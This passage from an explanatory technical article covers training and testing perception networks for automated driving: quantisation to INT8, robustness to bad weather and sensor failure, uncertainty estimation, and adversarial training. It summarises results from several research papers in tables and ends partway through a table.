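# Training driving AI for robustness and uncertainty, and verifying it on embedded hardware

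## How a driving network is trained, shrunk and installed in a car

Cars with driver assistance or automated driving use neural networks to detect people, vehicles and lane markings in sensor data, and in some designs also to choose the car's path. Engineers train such a network on large computers and usually test it there too, using 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32). The computer in the car has less power and memory, and it must produce results in time for the car to brake. Engineers therefore shrink the network, often by quantisation, which rounds its numbers to 8-bit integers (INT8). They then compile it into a program for a specific chip.

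Safety depends partly on the network's robustness and its uncertainty estimates. Robustness is how well the network keeps giving correct outputs when something disturbs its inputs or when they differ from its training data. The network should also estimate how uncertain each output is, so that the car's other systems can rely less on uncertain ones. Researchers mostly measure both using the FP32 network on a workstation. The car runs a numerically different version of the network under a deadline, so the results may not hold there.

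### What a network computes

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input here is the list of pixel values in a camera image. Each unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by factors called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, for example one that replaces every negative value with zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next:

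*activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)*

where the *x* are the inputs, the *w* the weights and *b* a constant that also comes from training. One run through all the layers, from image to output, is a forward pass. After training the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every frame.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. Suppose an image contains a pedestrian and the network gives "pedestrian" the probability *p*. A common loss is −ln *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. The training program calculates how the loss changes with each weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole collection of images.

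### Detecting people and planning a path

In a modular driving system, a pedestrian detector is one part among several. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which perception finds objects and estimates their speed, prediction forecasts where they will go over the next few seconds, planning picks a trajectory (the path the car will follow), and control turns it into steering and braking. Engineers can debug or replace each part separately, but the system is weak where the parts connect. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a detector may do well on detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that information in the original images may not reach the planner.

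An end-to-end system is trained as a whole to turn camera images into a trajectory. Most such systems still build some internal map or list of objects along the way, but they count as end-to-end under Guan and colleagues' definition because training couples every part to the final driving task. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses an intermediate design. Its networks pass learned signals to one another but also produce explicit objects, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo argues against going straight from pixels to steering commands, because it is hard to see how such a network reached a decision.

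Engineers can test a detector by scoring it one labelled image at a time, but a trajectory network influences what its cameras record next. Guan and colleagues describe how a small deviation can take the car into situations that are rare in the training data, where errors compound. Replaying a recording cannot show this, so developers also need closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated scene responds to what the car does.

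Trajectory networks also have to shrink more. Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters (weights and similar constants) and takes images from up to seven cameras. NVIDIA intends it for training compact models that run in the vehicle. These smaller models are trained to imitate its outputs, a method called distillation. The in-car version will have roughly 2 billion parameters, according to Nikkei Business Special's *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry event.

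### One pedestrian detector, step by step

A plain detector is easier to follow. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (Karjol and Hanna, 2026) gives the numbers for one before and after quantisation.

The images came from BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images in which annotators marked objects of ten classes. The network was trained on 70,000 of them and scored on 10,000. The training images contain 714,000 cars but only 91,000 pedestrians, 7,000 bicycles and 3,000 motorcycles, so the network gets the fewest examples of some of the people it most needs to detect.

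Karjol and Hanna used these images to train two sizes of YOLOv8, a widely used detector. The large network has 43.7 million parameters and the small one has 11.2 million. They also trained a second copy of the small network by distillation, with the large one as teacher. They trained each network for up to 50 passes through the images, which took seven hours for the large one on a data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

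A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. Researchers score it by comparing these boxes with the ones annotators drew. Precision is the share of the network's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. The usual summary is mAP50, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds and averages the result over the classes. For mAP50, a box counts as right if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. At FP32, the large network was clearly better, with an mAP50 of 0.595 against about 0.53 for both small ones. On pedestrians alone, it led by 0.685 to 0.613.

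Karjol and Hanna then quantised the networks to INT8. INT8 has only 256 values, so someone has to choose the range of real numbers they cover. Karjol and Hanna set the ranges by running 1,024 sample images through the finished networks, without retraining them. Engineers often call this step "calibration", but it is unrelated to the calibration of confidence. The table gives Karjol and Hanna's scores over all ten classes, FP32 first and INT8 second.

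| Network | mAP50 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.595 → 0.456 | 0.718 → 0.546 | 0.554 → 0.416 |
| Small, trained on labels only | 0.533 → 0.502 | 0.633 → 0.653 | 0.480 → 0.421 |
| Small, distilled | 0.532 → 0.502 | 0.716 → 0.748 | 0.483 → 0.423 |

The ranking reversed at INT8, so an engineer who chose by FP32 scores would have installed the worst network. Karjol and Hanna credit distillation with protecting the small network, but that network lost 5.8% of its mAP50 without a teacher and 5.6% with one, so its size looks like the better explanation. Distillation did improve precision.

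Recall gets too little attention in the paper's discussion. Out of every 1,000 labelled objects, the distilled network found 483 before quantisation and 423 after. False alarms became rarer, but more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms is a doubtful trade for a car that has to brake for people. The effect on pedestrian detection is unknown, because the separate pedestrian scores are for FP32 only.

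Karjol and Hanna attribute the large network's collapse to a wider spread of weights, but the choice of ranges can do as much damage by itself. The collapse therefore doesn't prove that large networks quantise badly. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) reports on a person detector for small aircraft that scored 0.702 in floating point. With identical weights, the INT8 version scored 0.694 using one way of setting the ranges and 0.361 using the software library's default.

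Engineers typically export the quantised network to ONNX, a common exchange format, and a compiler turns it into an inference engine, the program that does the forward passes on the chip. NVIDIA (2026) describes this process for its own compiler, TensorRT, in the edition of the developer guide for car computers. TensorRT removes computations that do not affect the output, merges and reorders others, and can run some of them at lower precision. It also times several implementations of each layer on the chip and picks the fastest. Those timings are noisy, so two builds from the same file can use different implementations. These may add the same numbers in a different order, which makes the outputs differ slightly because floating-point addition rounds at each step.

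A finished engine is more consistent, giving the same output for the same input in the same environment, except with two unusual layer types. An image can still give a different result when the chip processes it in a batch with other images. By default, NVIDIA guarantees an engine only for the GPU model and software versions used to build it. It is therefore safer to build the engine on the target hardware, the computer that will run the model in the car, and to measure again there. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) took this approach with a fruit detector, building each engine on the machine under test and scoring it again. Karjol and Hanna also used TensorRT, but on a desktop GPU. They leave the car-grade computer to future work, so their evidence does not cover running the model on the car's hardware.

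### Disturbances and attacks

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use, such as when a detector trained on lit city streets is used on an unlit country road. A corruption is a natural or technical disturbance of the sensor data, such as fog, motion blur or a camera that has stopped sending images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the network err, such as by adding a jacket pattern computed to make a detector miss the wearer.

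The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, warns in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that clothes that make people conspicuous to drivers may hide them from automatic braking systems. It tested three cars with a pedestrian dummy at 25 mph in the dark. Zino reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that two of the cars hit the dummy in 84% and 88% of runs and did not slow at all for reflective clothing, while the third avoided it in all but one run. Too few reflective jackets in the training images, a camera dazzled by the reflection, or a cautious braking rule could each explain the failures, and a test of the whole car cannot distinguish between these causes. The third car's result shows that the failure is avoidable.

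### Two kinds of uncertainty

A detector's output can be uncertain because the image is ambiguous or because the training data included nothing like it. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) brought this distinction into wide use in computer vision. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from the input. In the paper's street scenes, it was high at the edges of objects and for things far away. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from what the network never learned, and more training data can reduce it. In one image, the network failed to mark a footpath, and model uncertainty was high there but data uncertainty was not. A detector that reports only data uncertainty may therefore give no warning in an unfamiliar scene.

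The usual way to separate them is to ask several versions of the network and see whether they agree. Entropy, written *H*, measures the doubt in a prediction: 0 bits for certainty, 1 bit for an even choice between two answers. Then

*model uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)*

and the last term is the data uncertainty. Take two versions looking at a dim shape by the kerb. If both give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5, the total is 1 bit and all of it is data uncertainty. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is again 0.5 and the total again 1 bit, but each version alone has only 0.08 bits of doubt. The remaining 0.92 bits are disagreement, which counts as model uncertainty.

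The division is less clean than the formula suggests. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that it depends on the kind of model, since a richer model may explain what a simpler one treats as noise. A distant figure of a few pixels is ambiguous in a single frame but perhaps not in ten successive frames. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers, including Kendall and Gal, have used each of the two names for several different quantities. They also show that, with limited training data, the difference in the formula only estimates how much doubt more data would remove, and the estimate can be far off. The two terms are still useful for describing why a detector is unsure, but a number with either label needs testing like any other output.

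One can check a detector's confidence calibration by counting its correct detections. If it puts 1,000 boxes around supposed pedestrians with a confidence of 0.9, about 900 of the boxes should contain a pedestrian. If only 700 do, the detector is overconfident, and a braking rule that relies on the 0.9 will brake when no pedestrian is there far more often than its designers expected. Karjol and Hanna write that distillation transfers "confidence calibration", but they measured precision, which can be high even when the detector attaches the wrong confidence to its boxes.

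### The deadline, and the network that meets it

At 60 mph a car travels about 2.7 m in 100 milliseconds, and twice that in 200. The delay that matters is the total time from camera to brakes, so the detector can use only part of it. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) calls this total "pixels-to-actuation" latency and describes a computer that handles 13 cameras and does all its processing on board.

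Speed figures for a single network can be misleading. Karjol and Hanna's distilled detector processed 464 images a second on their desktop GPU, or one every 2.2 milliseconds. That is an average, but even the slowest pass must meet the deadline. It is also the time for one forward pass, and comparing several versions of a network takes several. Twenty passes in a row would take 43 milliseconds, during which a car at 60 mph travels more than a metre. A method that reports uncertainty well on a workstation may therefore be too slow in the car.

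The network installed in a car may also use lower-precision arithmetic than the version that was tested. *FALCON* (2026) describes a camera system that works out which parts of the space around a car are occupied. Its accelerator chip cannot run FP32, and the INT8 version on the board keeps 92.8% of the FP32 score. That average does not show whether the lost 7.2% came from empty road or from people in fog, or whether the network's confidence figures are still as reliable. Robustness tests and mathematical proofs done on the FP32 weights do not answer these questions either, because the car cannot run that version.

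## Training for bad weather, sensor faults and unfamiliar scenes

Most images in the large driving datasets show clear days, so a network trained on them learns from few examples of fog, snow or a failed camera. Engineers can add examples of these conditions, simulate them, or switch off sensors during training so that the network learns to use the remaining ones. Each method assumes something about the conditions the car will meet. The experiments below tested networks before any quantisation to INT8.

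### Scoring robustness

A corruption benchmark applies simulated disturbances of several strengths to an ordinary test set. Three common ones build on nuScenes, a public collection of street scenes recorded with six cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. nuScenes-C simulates weather, and nuScenes-R simulates sensor failures such as a lidar that covers only part of the surroundings. RoboBEV tests camera networks that produce a bird's-eye view (BEV), a map of the scene from above. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) summarises the RoboBEV findings. Detection dropped sharply under fog, snow, low light and motion blur, and the size of the drop varied between designs.

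Researchers report a score for each disturbance at each severity, and often condense these into one figure:

*retained performance = average score under disturbance ÷ score on clean data*

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC, a public collection of driving scenes in bad conditions. These are the mAP50 scores of one detector, YOLO11m.

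| | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.831 | 0.826 | 0.784 | 0.835 | 0.652 |
| Buses | 0.623 | 0.693 | 0.299 | 0.260 | 0.139 |
| Trucks | 0.634 | 0.659 | 0.499 | 0.392 | 0.057 |
| People | 0.639 | 0.573 | 0.488 | 0.575 | 0.418 |
| Average | 0.682 | 0.688 | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.317 |

The detector's mean score across the four bad-weather conditions is 0.509, which is 75% of its clear-weather score of 0.682. At night alone it retains 46%, and on trucks at night 9%. The truck figure is imprecise because the night images contain only 22 trucks, of which the detector found five. The result for people is more reliable because the same images contain 829 of them. Recall for people fell from 55% in clear weather to 36% at night.

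The fog average is slightly higher than the clear-weather average. Fog doesn't help detectors, so the two collections must differ in difficulty for other reasons, and part of every drop in the table may be unrelated to weather.

Retained performance can also favour the worse detector. Faster R-CNN, an older design, retained 80% of its score, the most of the five detectors, but it started from 0.559 and scored below YOLO11m in all four conditions. A worst-case score is less likely to favour a weak detector. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest score over all corruptions at a given severity.

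### Collecting and reweighting rare conditions

The most direct remedy is to record more fog, or to make the existing foggy images count for more. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training images. To minimise the average loss in use instead, the training program multiplies each image's loss by a weight:

*weight of a condition = its share of driving in use ÷ its share of the training images*

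If fog makes up 5% of driving but 1% of the images, foggy images get a weight of 5 and the others 0.96. Showing the foggy images five times as often has a similar effect. An engineer might raise the weight further, reasoning that a miss in fog is more likely to end in a crash.

This assumes that the frequency of each condition is known and that the available foggy images resemble the fog the car will encounter. Repeating a few hundred images doesn't teach the network about kinds of fog missing from them. Conditions can also interfere with one another during training. *AW-MoE* (2026) reports that training a single network on mixed real weather pulled it in conflicting directions and made its performance unstable.

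Training on a condition is not enough by itself to make a system perform well in it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRUISE*, used real recordings of highways, cities, night and rain to train systems that combine several sensors. Their own system, CRUISE, reached an average precision of 76% on highways and 76% at night, but only 44% in rain. The six other systems they compared scored between 40% and 45% in rain. With simulated blur, bad exposure and lidar noise, CRUISE still scored about 66%, so these were a much milder test than the rain recordings.

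### Simulating fog and generating scenes

Clear images are plentiful, so many researchers add the weather afterwards. The standard formula for fog mixes each pixel with the colour of the fog:

*foggy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour, where t = e^(−βd)*

Here *d* is the distance to the object and *β* grows with the density of the fog. If visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, *β* is about 3 divided by the visibility. At a visibility of 150 m, 37% of the light from an object 50 m away reaches the camera, and light scattered by the fog replaces the rest.

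Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, added synthetic fog to 270,000 clear daytime images from Waymo's public dataset. They made one training set with a uniform visibility of 150 m and another with five visibilities from 50 to 300 m. On simulated fog at 150 m, a detector trained on the clear images scored 0.264 mAP, and training on either foggy set raised the score to 0.319. On simulated fog of mixed density, training on the mixed set gave a slightly higher score than training on the uniform one, at 0.312 against 0.305.

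Accuracy in clear weather fell from 0.335 to 0.308 with the mixed set and to 0.293 with the uniform one. Those detectors trained only on foggy copies, so keeping some clear images in the training data might prevent much of the drop.

The method assumes that simulated fog affects a detector as real fog does, and that labels from the clear images are still correct after fog is added. Mohamed and Huang kept every bounding box. At 50 m visibility, a car 100 m away contributes about 0.25% of the light in its pixels, so the detector trains on boxes around objects that nobody could see.

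A simulator can build a scene and repeat it in different weather. *FogDrive* (2026) contains about 660 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, with the same streets and traffic at graded fog densities, which real recordings cannot provide. Training on several fog densities worked better than training on one. Training on foggy images also worked better than removing fog from images before detection, and the usual measures of image quality did not predict how well detection worked.

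Generative models produce variants of real recordings. In NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), adding seven synthetic clips for each real one to the training data improved lane and object detection, especially in extreme weather and at night. The gain in lane detection was largest, at 6%, when only 2,000 real clips were available. This approach assumes that the generator has learned what rare conditions look like.

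### Changing one object at a time

In *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sahu, Sural and colleagues (2025) used a program that cuts out a single object, randomly changes its hue, saturation or brightness, and puts it back in the same place, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. This assumes that a detector should find an object whatever its colour, which is less obviously true for traffic cones than for cars.

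They took 10,000 images from NuImages, a companion to nuScenes, and used 6,999 for training. From these they made 97,778 recoloured images, about 14 for each original, and trained the largest version of YOLOv8 for 100 passes. The scores are mAP50-95, which is stricter than mAP50 because it averages over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%.

| Class | Original images | Single objects recoloured | Whole image recoloured |
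|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.384 | 0.407 | 0.383 |
| Pedestrians | 0.298 | 0.314 | 0.292 |
| Vehicles | 0.528 | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Cones | 0.350 | 0.382 | 0.344 |
| Barriers | 0.359 | 0.397 | 0.371 |

Every class improved, including cones. However, some of the gain may come from longer training, because 100 passes through 14 times as many images is 14 times as much training, and the paper gives no image count for the whole-image version. The test images came from the same collection as the training images and were not sorted by light or weather, so the result is evidence of better accuracy in familiar conditions but provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

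Random recolouring can give pedestrians impossible skin and hair colours, so Sahu and colleagues also used a generative model to add new pedestrians to 2,072 images. They report only that the results were similar.

Recolouring can also flag doubtful detections while the car is driving. The program recolours each detected object several times, reruns the detector and measures how much the confidence and the box vary. At a low confidence threshold, discarding the unstable detections left 4,156 correct detections and 908 false alarms, compared with 3,349 and 938 for the plain detector at its usual threshold. Sahu and colleagues tuned the settings on the test images, which makes the result look better than it should. The reruns also slowed processing to five images a second on a data-centre GPU, so a car at 60 mph would travel more than 5 m per image.

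### Switching off sensors during training

A car that carries both cameras and lidar should be able to keep driving if one of them fails, at least long enough to stop. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested BEVFusion, a widely used network that merges data from the two sensors into one bird's-eye view. When the lidar failed, the network detected nothing, although all six cameras still worked. It had learned to depend on the lidar's precise distances and couldn't detect objects from images alone.

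Sensor dropout removes sensors at random during training. Zhang and colleagues used both cameras and lidar in half of the training samples, only the cameras in a quarter and only the lidar in a quarter. This assumes that when a sensor fails in use, its data will be completely missing.

Applied to BEVFusion alone, dropout worked badly. Zhang and colleagues therefore built Grace-BEV, which adds a second route from images to bird's-eye view that needs no lidar, and trained it in three phases:

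1. They trained the camera route alone, starting from a finished camera-only detector.
2. They froze the parts that process each sensor. With sensor dropout switched on, they trained only the router, which decides how much to use each image route, and the block that merges the result with the lidar data.
3. They unfroze everything and trained it together at a very low learning rate, still with dropout.

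The scores are mean average precision (mAP) on a scale of 0 to 100. On nuScenes, a detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre, measured along the ground.

| Network and training | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, ordinary training | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion with sensor dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| Grace-BEV, all three phases | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
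| Grace-BEV without phase 1 | 23.4 | 2.1 | 21.8 |
| CMT, with the same dropout proportions | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |

The camera-only detector from phase 1 scores 32.6, so Grace-BEV without lidar does about as well as its cameras allow. The score of 23.4 without phase 1 is harder to interpret. A network that does so badly with both sensors working is probably undertrained, and phases 2 and 3 last only three passes each. CMT is a different and larger design, and its scores suggest that dropout need not reduce accuracy on clean data. BEVFusion's poor result with dropout may be due to that network or its training schedule.

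Training Grace-BEV to handle the loss of one sensor did not prepare it to lose the other. When Zhang and colleagues never removed the lidar in training, the model scored 5.2 without it. When they never removed the cameras, it scored 34.8 without them, well below ordinary BEVFusion. Grace-BEV handled partial failures better. With the lidar limited to a 120° view, it scored 41.1 against BEVFusion's 20.2, although neither model had trained on that fault.

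Grace-BEV also beat BEVFusion in all 25 combinations of five simulated weather types and five severities, although its training included no simulated weather. It averaged 56.2 across the 25, or 82% of its clean score. In the heaviest snow it scored 2.5, or 4% of its clean score, while BEVFusion scored 0.5.

### Disturbances absent from training

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, tested this kind of carry-over directly, by training on five disturbances and testing on five others. RESBev is an add-on for networks that produce a bird's-eye view. It takes the network's internal map from the previous moment and the car's own movement, and predicts what the map should look like now. It then searches the map computed from the current, disturbed images for information that fits the prediction:

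*repaired map = predicted map + α × matching information from the current images*

The network learns to set *α*, between 0 and 1, according to how much the current images can contribute. In training, the current images are always disturbed, and the loss penalises any difference between the repaired map and the map that clean images would give.

Zhuo and colleagues added RESBev to four networks. They used fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two kinds of adversarial attack in training, and held out snow, darkness, dead cameras, noise and a third attack. They scored how well the predicted vehicle areas overlapped the true ones, from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the score without RESBev and then with it, both averaged over three severities.

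| Base network | Clean | Trained disturbances | Held-out disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 → 33.3 | 10.0 → 29.0 | 9.2 → 28.8 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 → 55.9 | 15.5 → 32.8 | 16.0 → 33.1 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 → 43.1 | 16.1 → 31.6 | 14.0 → 31.7 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 → 47.0 | 23.4 → 38.8 | 24.6 → 39.5 |

The gains are as large on held-out disturbances as on trained ones, though some of the held-out ones closely resemble those used in training. Brightness multiplies every pixel by a number above 1 and darkness by a number below 1, while lost frames and dead cameras both remove current views. Snow and noise are a better test, and the gains held there too.

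More strangely, the severity of the disturbance hardly affects the results. With RESBev, LSS scores 28.4 with one of six cameras dead and 28.3 with four dead. If the network relied heavily on its current images, losing three more cameras should lower the score further. RESBev may be getting most of its answer from the previous moment, which would explain why the type of disturbance hardly matters either. That would also be dangerous, because earlier images don't show a car that has just pulled out. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that prediction cannot anticipate such events and rely on the second step to catch them.

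In a longer test, however, LSS with RESBev lost only about 2% of its score after 50 disturbed frames in a row. A prediction with no new information should have drifted further, which suggests that RESBev still gets some information from the disturbed frames. A separate score for vehicles that have just come into view would settle whether it does. Speed is a problem either way. RESBev slowed BEVFormer from 2.7 to 2.4 images a second, and a car at 60 mph travels about 11 m in the time it now takes to process one image.

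### From simulated to real weather

All of RESBev's disturbances were simulated, and so was the weather in the Grace-BEV tests. Simulated tests would still be useful for choosing between networks if the networks that do well in them also do well on real roads. Agnihotri and colleagues checked this for networks that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing their scores under 15 simulated corruptions with their scores on ACDC's real images. A correlation of 1 between the two scores would mean that the simulated score predicts the real one perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it does not help predict it.

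Averaged over all corruptions, the correlation was 0.76. It was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than simulated fog did. The correlation between simulated brightness and real night was 0.27, which is unsurprising because that corruption makes images lighter. Engineers can use even a high correlation only to rank networks, not to estimate how many pedestrians the best one will miss.

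The most discouraging result for training comes from Mohamed and Huang, who also tested their detectors on 1,140 real foggy images. The detector trained on clear images scored 0.065, compared with 0.063 for the one trained on uniform simulated fog and 0.059 for the one trained on mixed fog. The gain from simulated fog had disappeared, and the more varied training set did worst. People had judged this fog more realistic than an older method's in 93% of comparisons, but its realistic look did not help. The scores are too low for fog to be the only difficulty, and the real images come from a different region than Waymo's.

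Training on real foggy images helped far more. A detector trained on roughly 800 of them, without any simulated fog, scored 0.255 on the held-out images. Training on simulated fog beforehand lowered the score slightly at the usual learning rate, but raised it to between 0.257 and 0.267 at ten times that rate. However, Mohamed and Huang chose the higher rate by its test scores and compared the results with a baseline trained at the usual rate, so the small gain may have come from the higher rate rather than the simulated fog.

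*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) describes earlier studies with better results, in which simulated fog improved the labelling of real foggy scenes and simulated rain improved detection in real rain. The amount of real data may partly explain the difference. Mohamed and Huang's clear-weather detector had already been trained on 270,000 real images, and *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* found synthetic clips most useful when real ones were scarce.

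Tests on real weather are often small additions to simulated ones. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), for instance, relies mainly on KITTI-C, a benchmark with 27 simulated corruptions, and adds 442 real fog samples. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, went further. They trained lidar-radar detectors on real data from normal weather, rain and sleet, then tested them on those conditions and on fog, overcast skies, light snow and heavy snow, which they had left out of training. Their method uses the radar signal, which weather disturbs less, to shift the network's internal lidar data towards what it would be in clear weather.

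The new method averaged 42.2% average precision over the four unseen conditions, compared with 34.5% for the best existing method. In rain, which both methods had trained on, it scored slightly lower, 41.8% against 43.6%. So robustness can carry over to real weather that a network wasn't trained on, but only partly. In heavy snow, the new method scored 26.3%, about half its score in normal weather.

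## Training against deliberately altered inputs

Unlike fog, which affects every network, an attack can be designed to do the most damage to one particular network. Adversarial training prepares a network for such attacks by searching for a damaging change to each training image, then training the network to give the correct answer anyway. The methods apply well beyond pedestrian detection. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists traffic-sign recognition, lane marking, lidar perception and trajectory prediction among the tasks at risk.

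### A search inside the training loop

The classic formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It nests one problem inside another:

*minimise over the weights: average over all images of [ maximum over permitted δ of loss(image + δ, label) ]*

Here *δ* is the change to the image, which may alter no pixel value by more than a budget *ε*. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common budget is 8, written 8/255. People hardly notice changes this small. The inner problem, in square brackets, is an attack on the current network. The outer problem is ordinary training on the altered images the attack finds.

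Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which works in general terms like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Calculate how the loss changes with each pixel value, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Move the pixel values a little in the direction that raises the loss.
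4. Bring any value that has left the budget back to its edge, and repeat from step 2 a few times.

The search may miss the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and got very similar final losses, so searches of this kind probably miss little, though failed attacks don't prove this. Training with a faster search that took a single large step did not work at this budget, because the network learned to handle only the narrow set of altered images that search produced and stayed defenceless against the longer search.

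On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, their network classified 87.3% of the clean images and 45.8% of the attacked ones correctly. With ordinary training, the same design classified 95.2% of the clean images correctly.

The search also typically makes training more than ten times slower, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). At that rate, the seven hours that Karjol and Hanna needed to train their large detector would become about three days. The network still runs as fast as before in the car, which makes this defence attractive for embedded hardware.

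Training against deliberately altered inputs requires larger networks than ordinary training does. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the full search, some assigned every image to the same class, even though ordinary training had made them accurate. An engineer who chooses a small network to save power may therefore be unable to train it this way.

### TRADES and the balance between two errors

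Zhang, Xing and colleagues use a toy example to show that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Points on a line belong to two classes in alternating stripes, each as wide as the furthest an attacker can move a point. A perfect classifier makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. Real images of pedestrians are not this close to real images of cars, so the example shows only that a conflict is possible.

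Their method, TRADES, gives the engineer a dial between the two goals:

*loss = loss(output for the clean image, label) + β × maximum difference between the outputs for the clean and altered images*

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second rewards answers that change little when the input is altered. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) expresses that change as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the class probabilities for the original and altered inputs are identical. Zhang, Xing and colleagues' results are for one network on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of about 8/255.

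| β | Correct on clean images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising *β* from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2. Raising it further to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 6.0.

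The second term needs no label, so training can also use unlabelled recordings, which are cheap to collect for anyone with a fleet of cars. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* combines TRADES with unlabelled images and uses a network trained in the ordinary way to supply the missing labels.

### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean accuracy without giving the score the same network would have reached after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, all 30 models had an ordinarily trained counterpart of the same design. The robust models' clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average, with a budget of 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the average drop for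 models with exact counterparts was 7.9 points at 8/255.

These averages are rough. The ordinary scores come from published papers and model collections, so the averages reflect differences in training recipe as well as the effect of robustness. One robust ImageNet model beat its counterpart by 0.4 points. For about half of the 186 models, Bunzel had to use a related design as the counterpart. The newest model dates from 2024, and none is a detector.

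The field has advanced considerably since 2017. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.3% under a standard set of strong attacks.

Some of the remaining loss in clean accuracy looks avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified training images that the network classified correctly but would misclassify under an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening the attack on these images hardly affected robustness, and a suitable strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images reduced robustness considerably. The usual practice of attacking every image at full strength may therefore distort the boundary between classes for no benefit.

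Another approach is to start from a good network and hold on to what it already does well. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, tried this on networks that work out where a camera is by finding the most similar photograph in a collection with known locations. An attack with a budget of only 1/255 left two current networks with at most 0.2% correct matches. Kira and colleagues retrained them with a loss of three parts:

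*loss = ordinary loss on clean photos + ranking loss on attacked photos + (distance between the new network's output for the attacked photo and the original network's output for the clean photo)²*

The last term is the anchor. Plain adversarial training leaves it out and uses a simpler ranking loss. In a separate comparison, the simpler loss made no difference to robustness. The table gives the percentage of correct first matches for SuperVLAD, one of the networks, averaged over four test collections. Each retrained version is the most robust one from its training run.

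| Training | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
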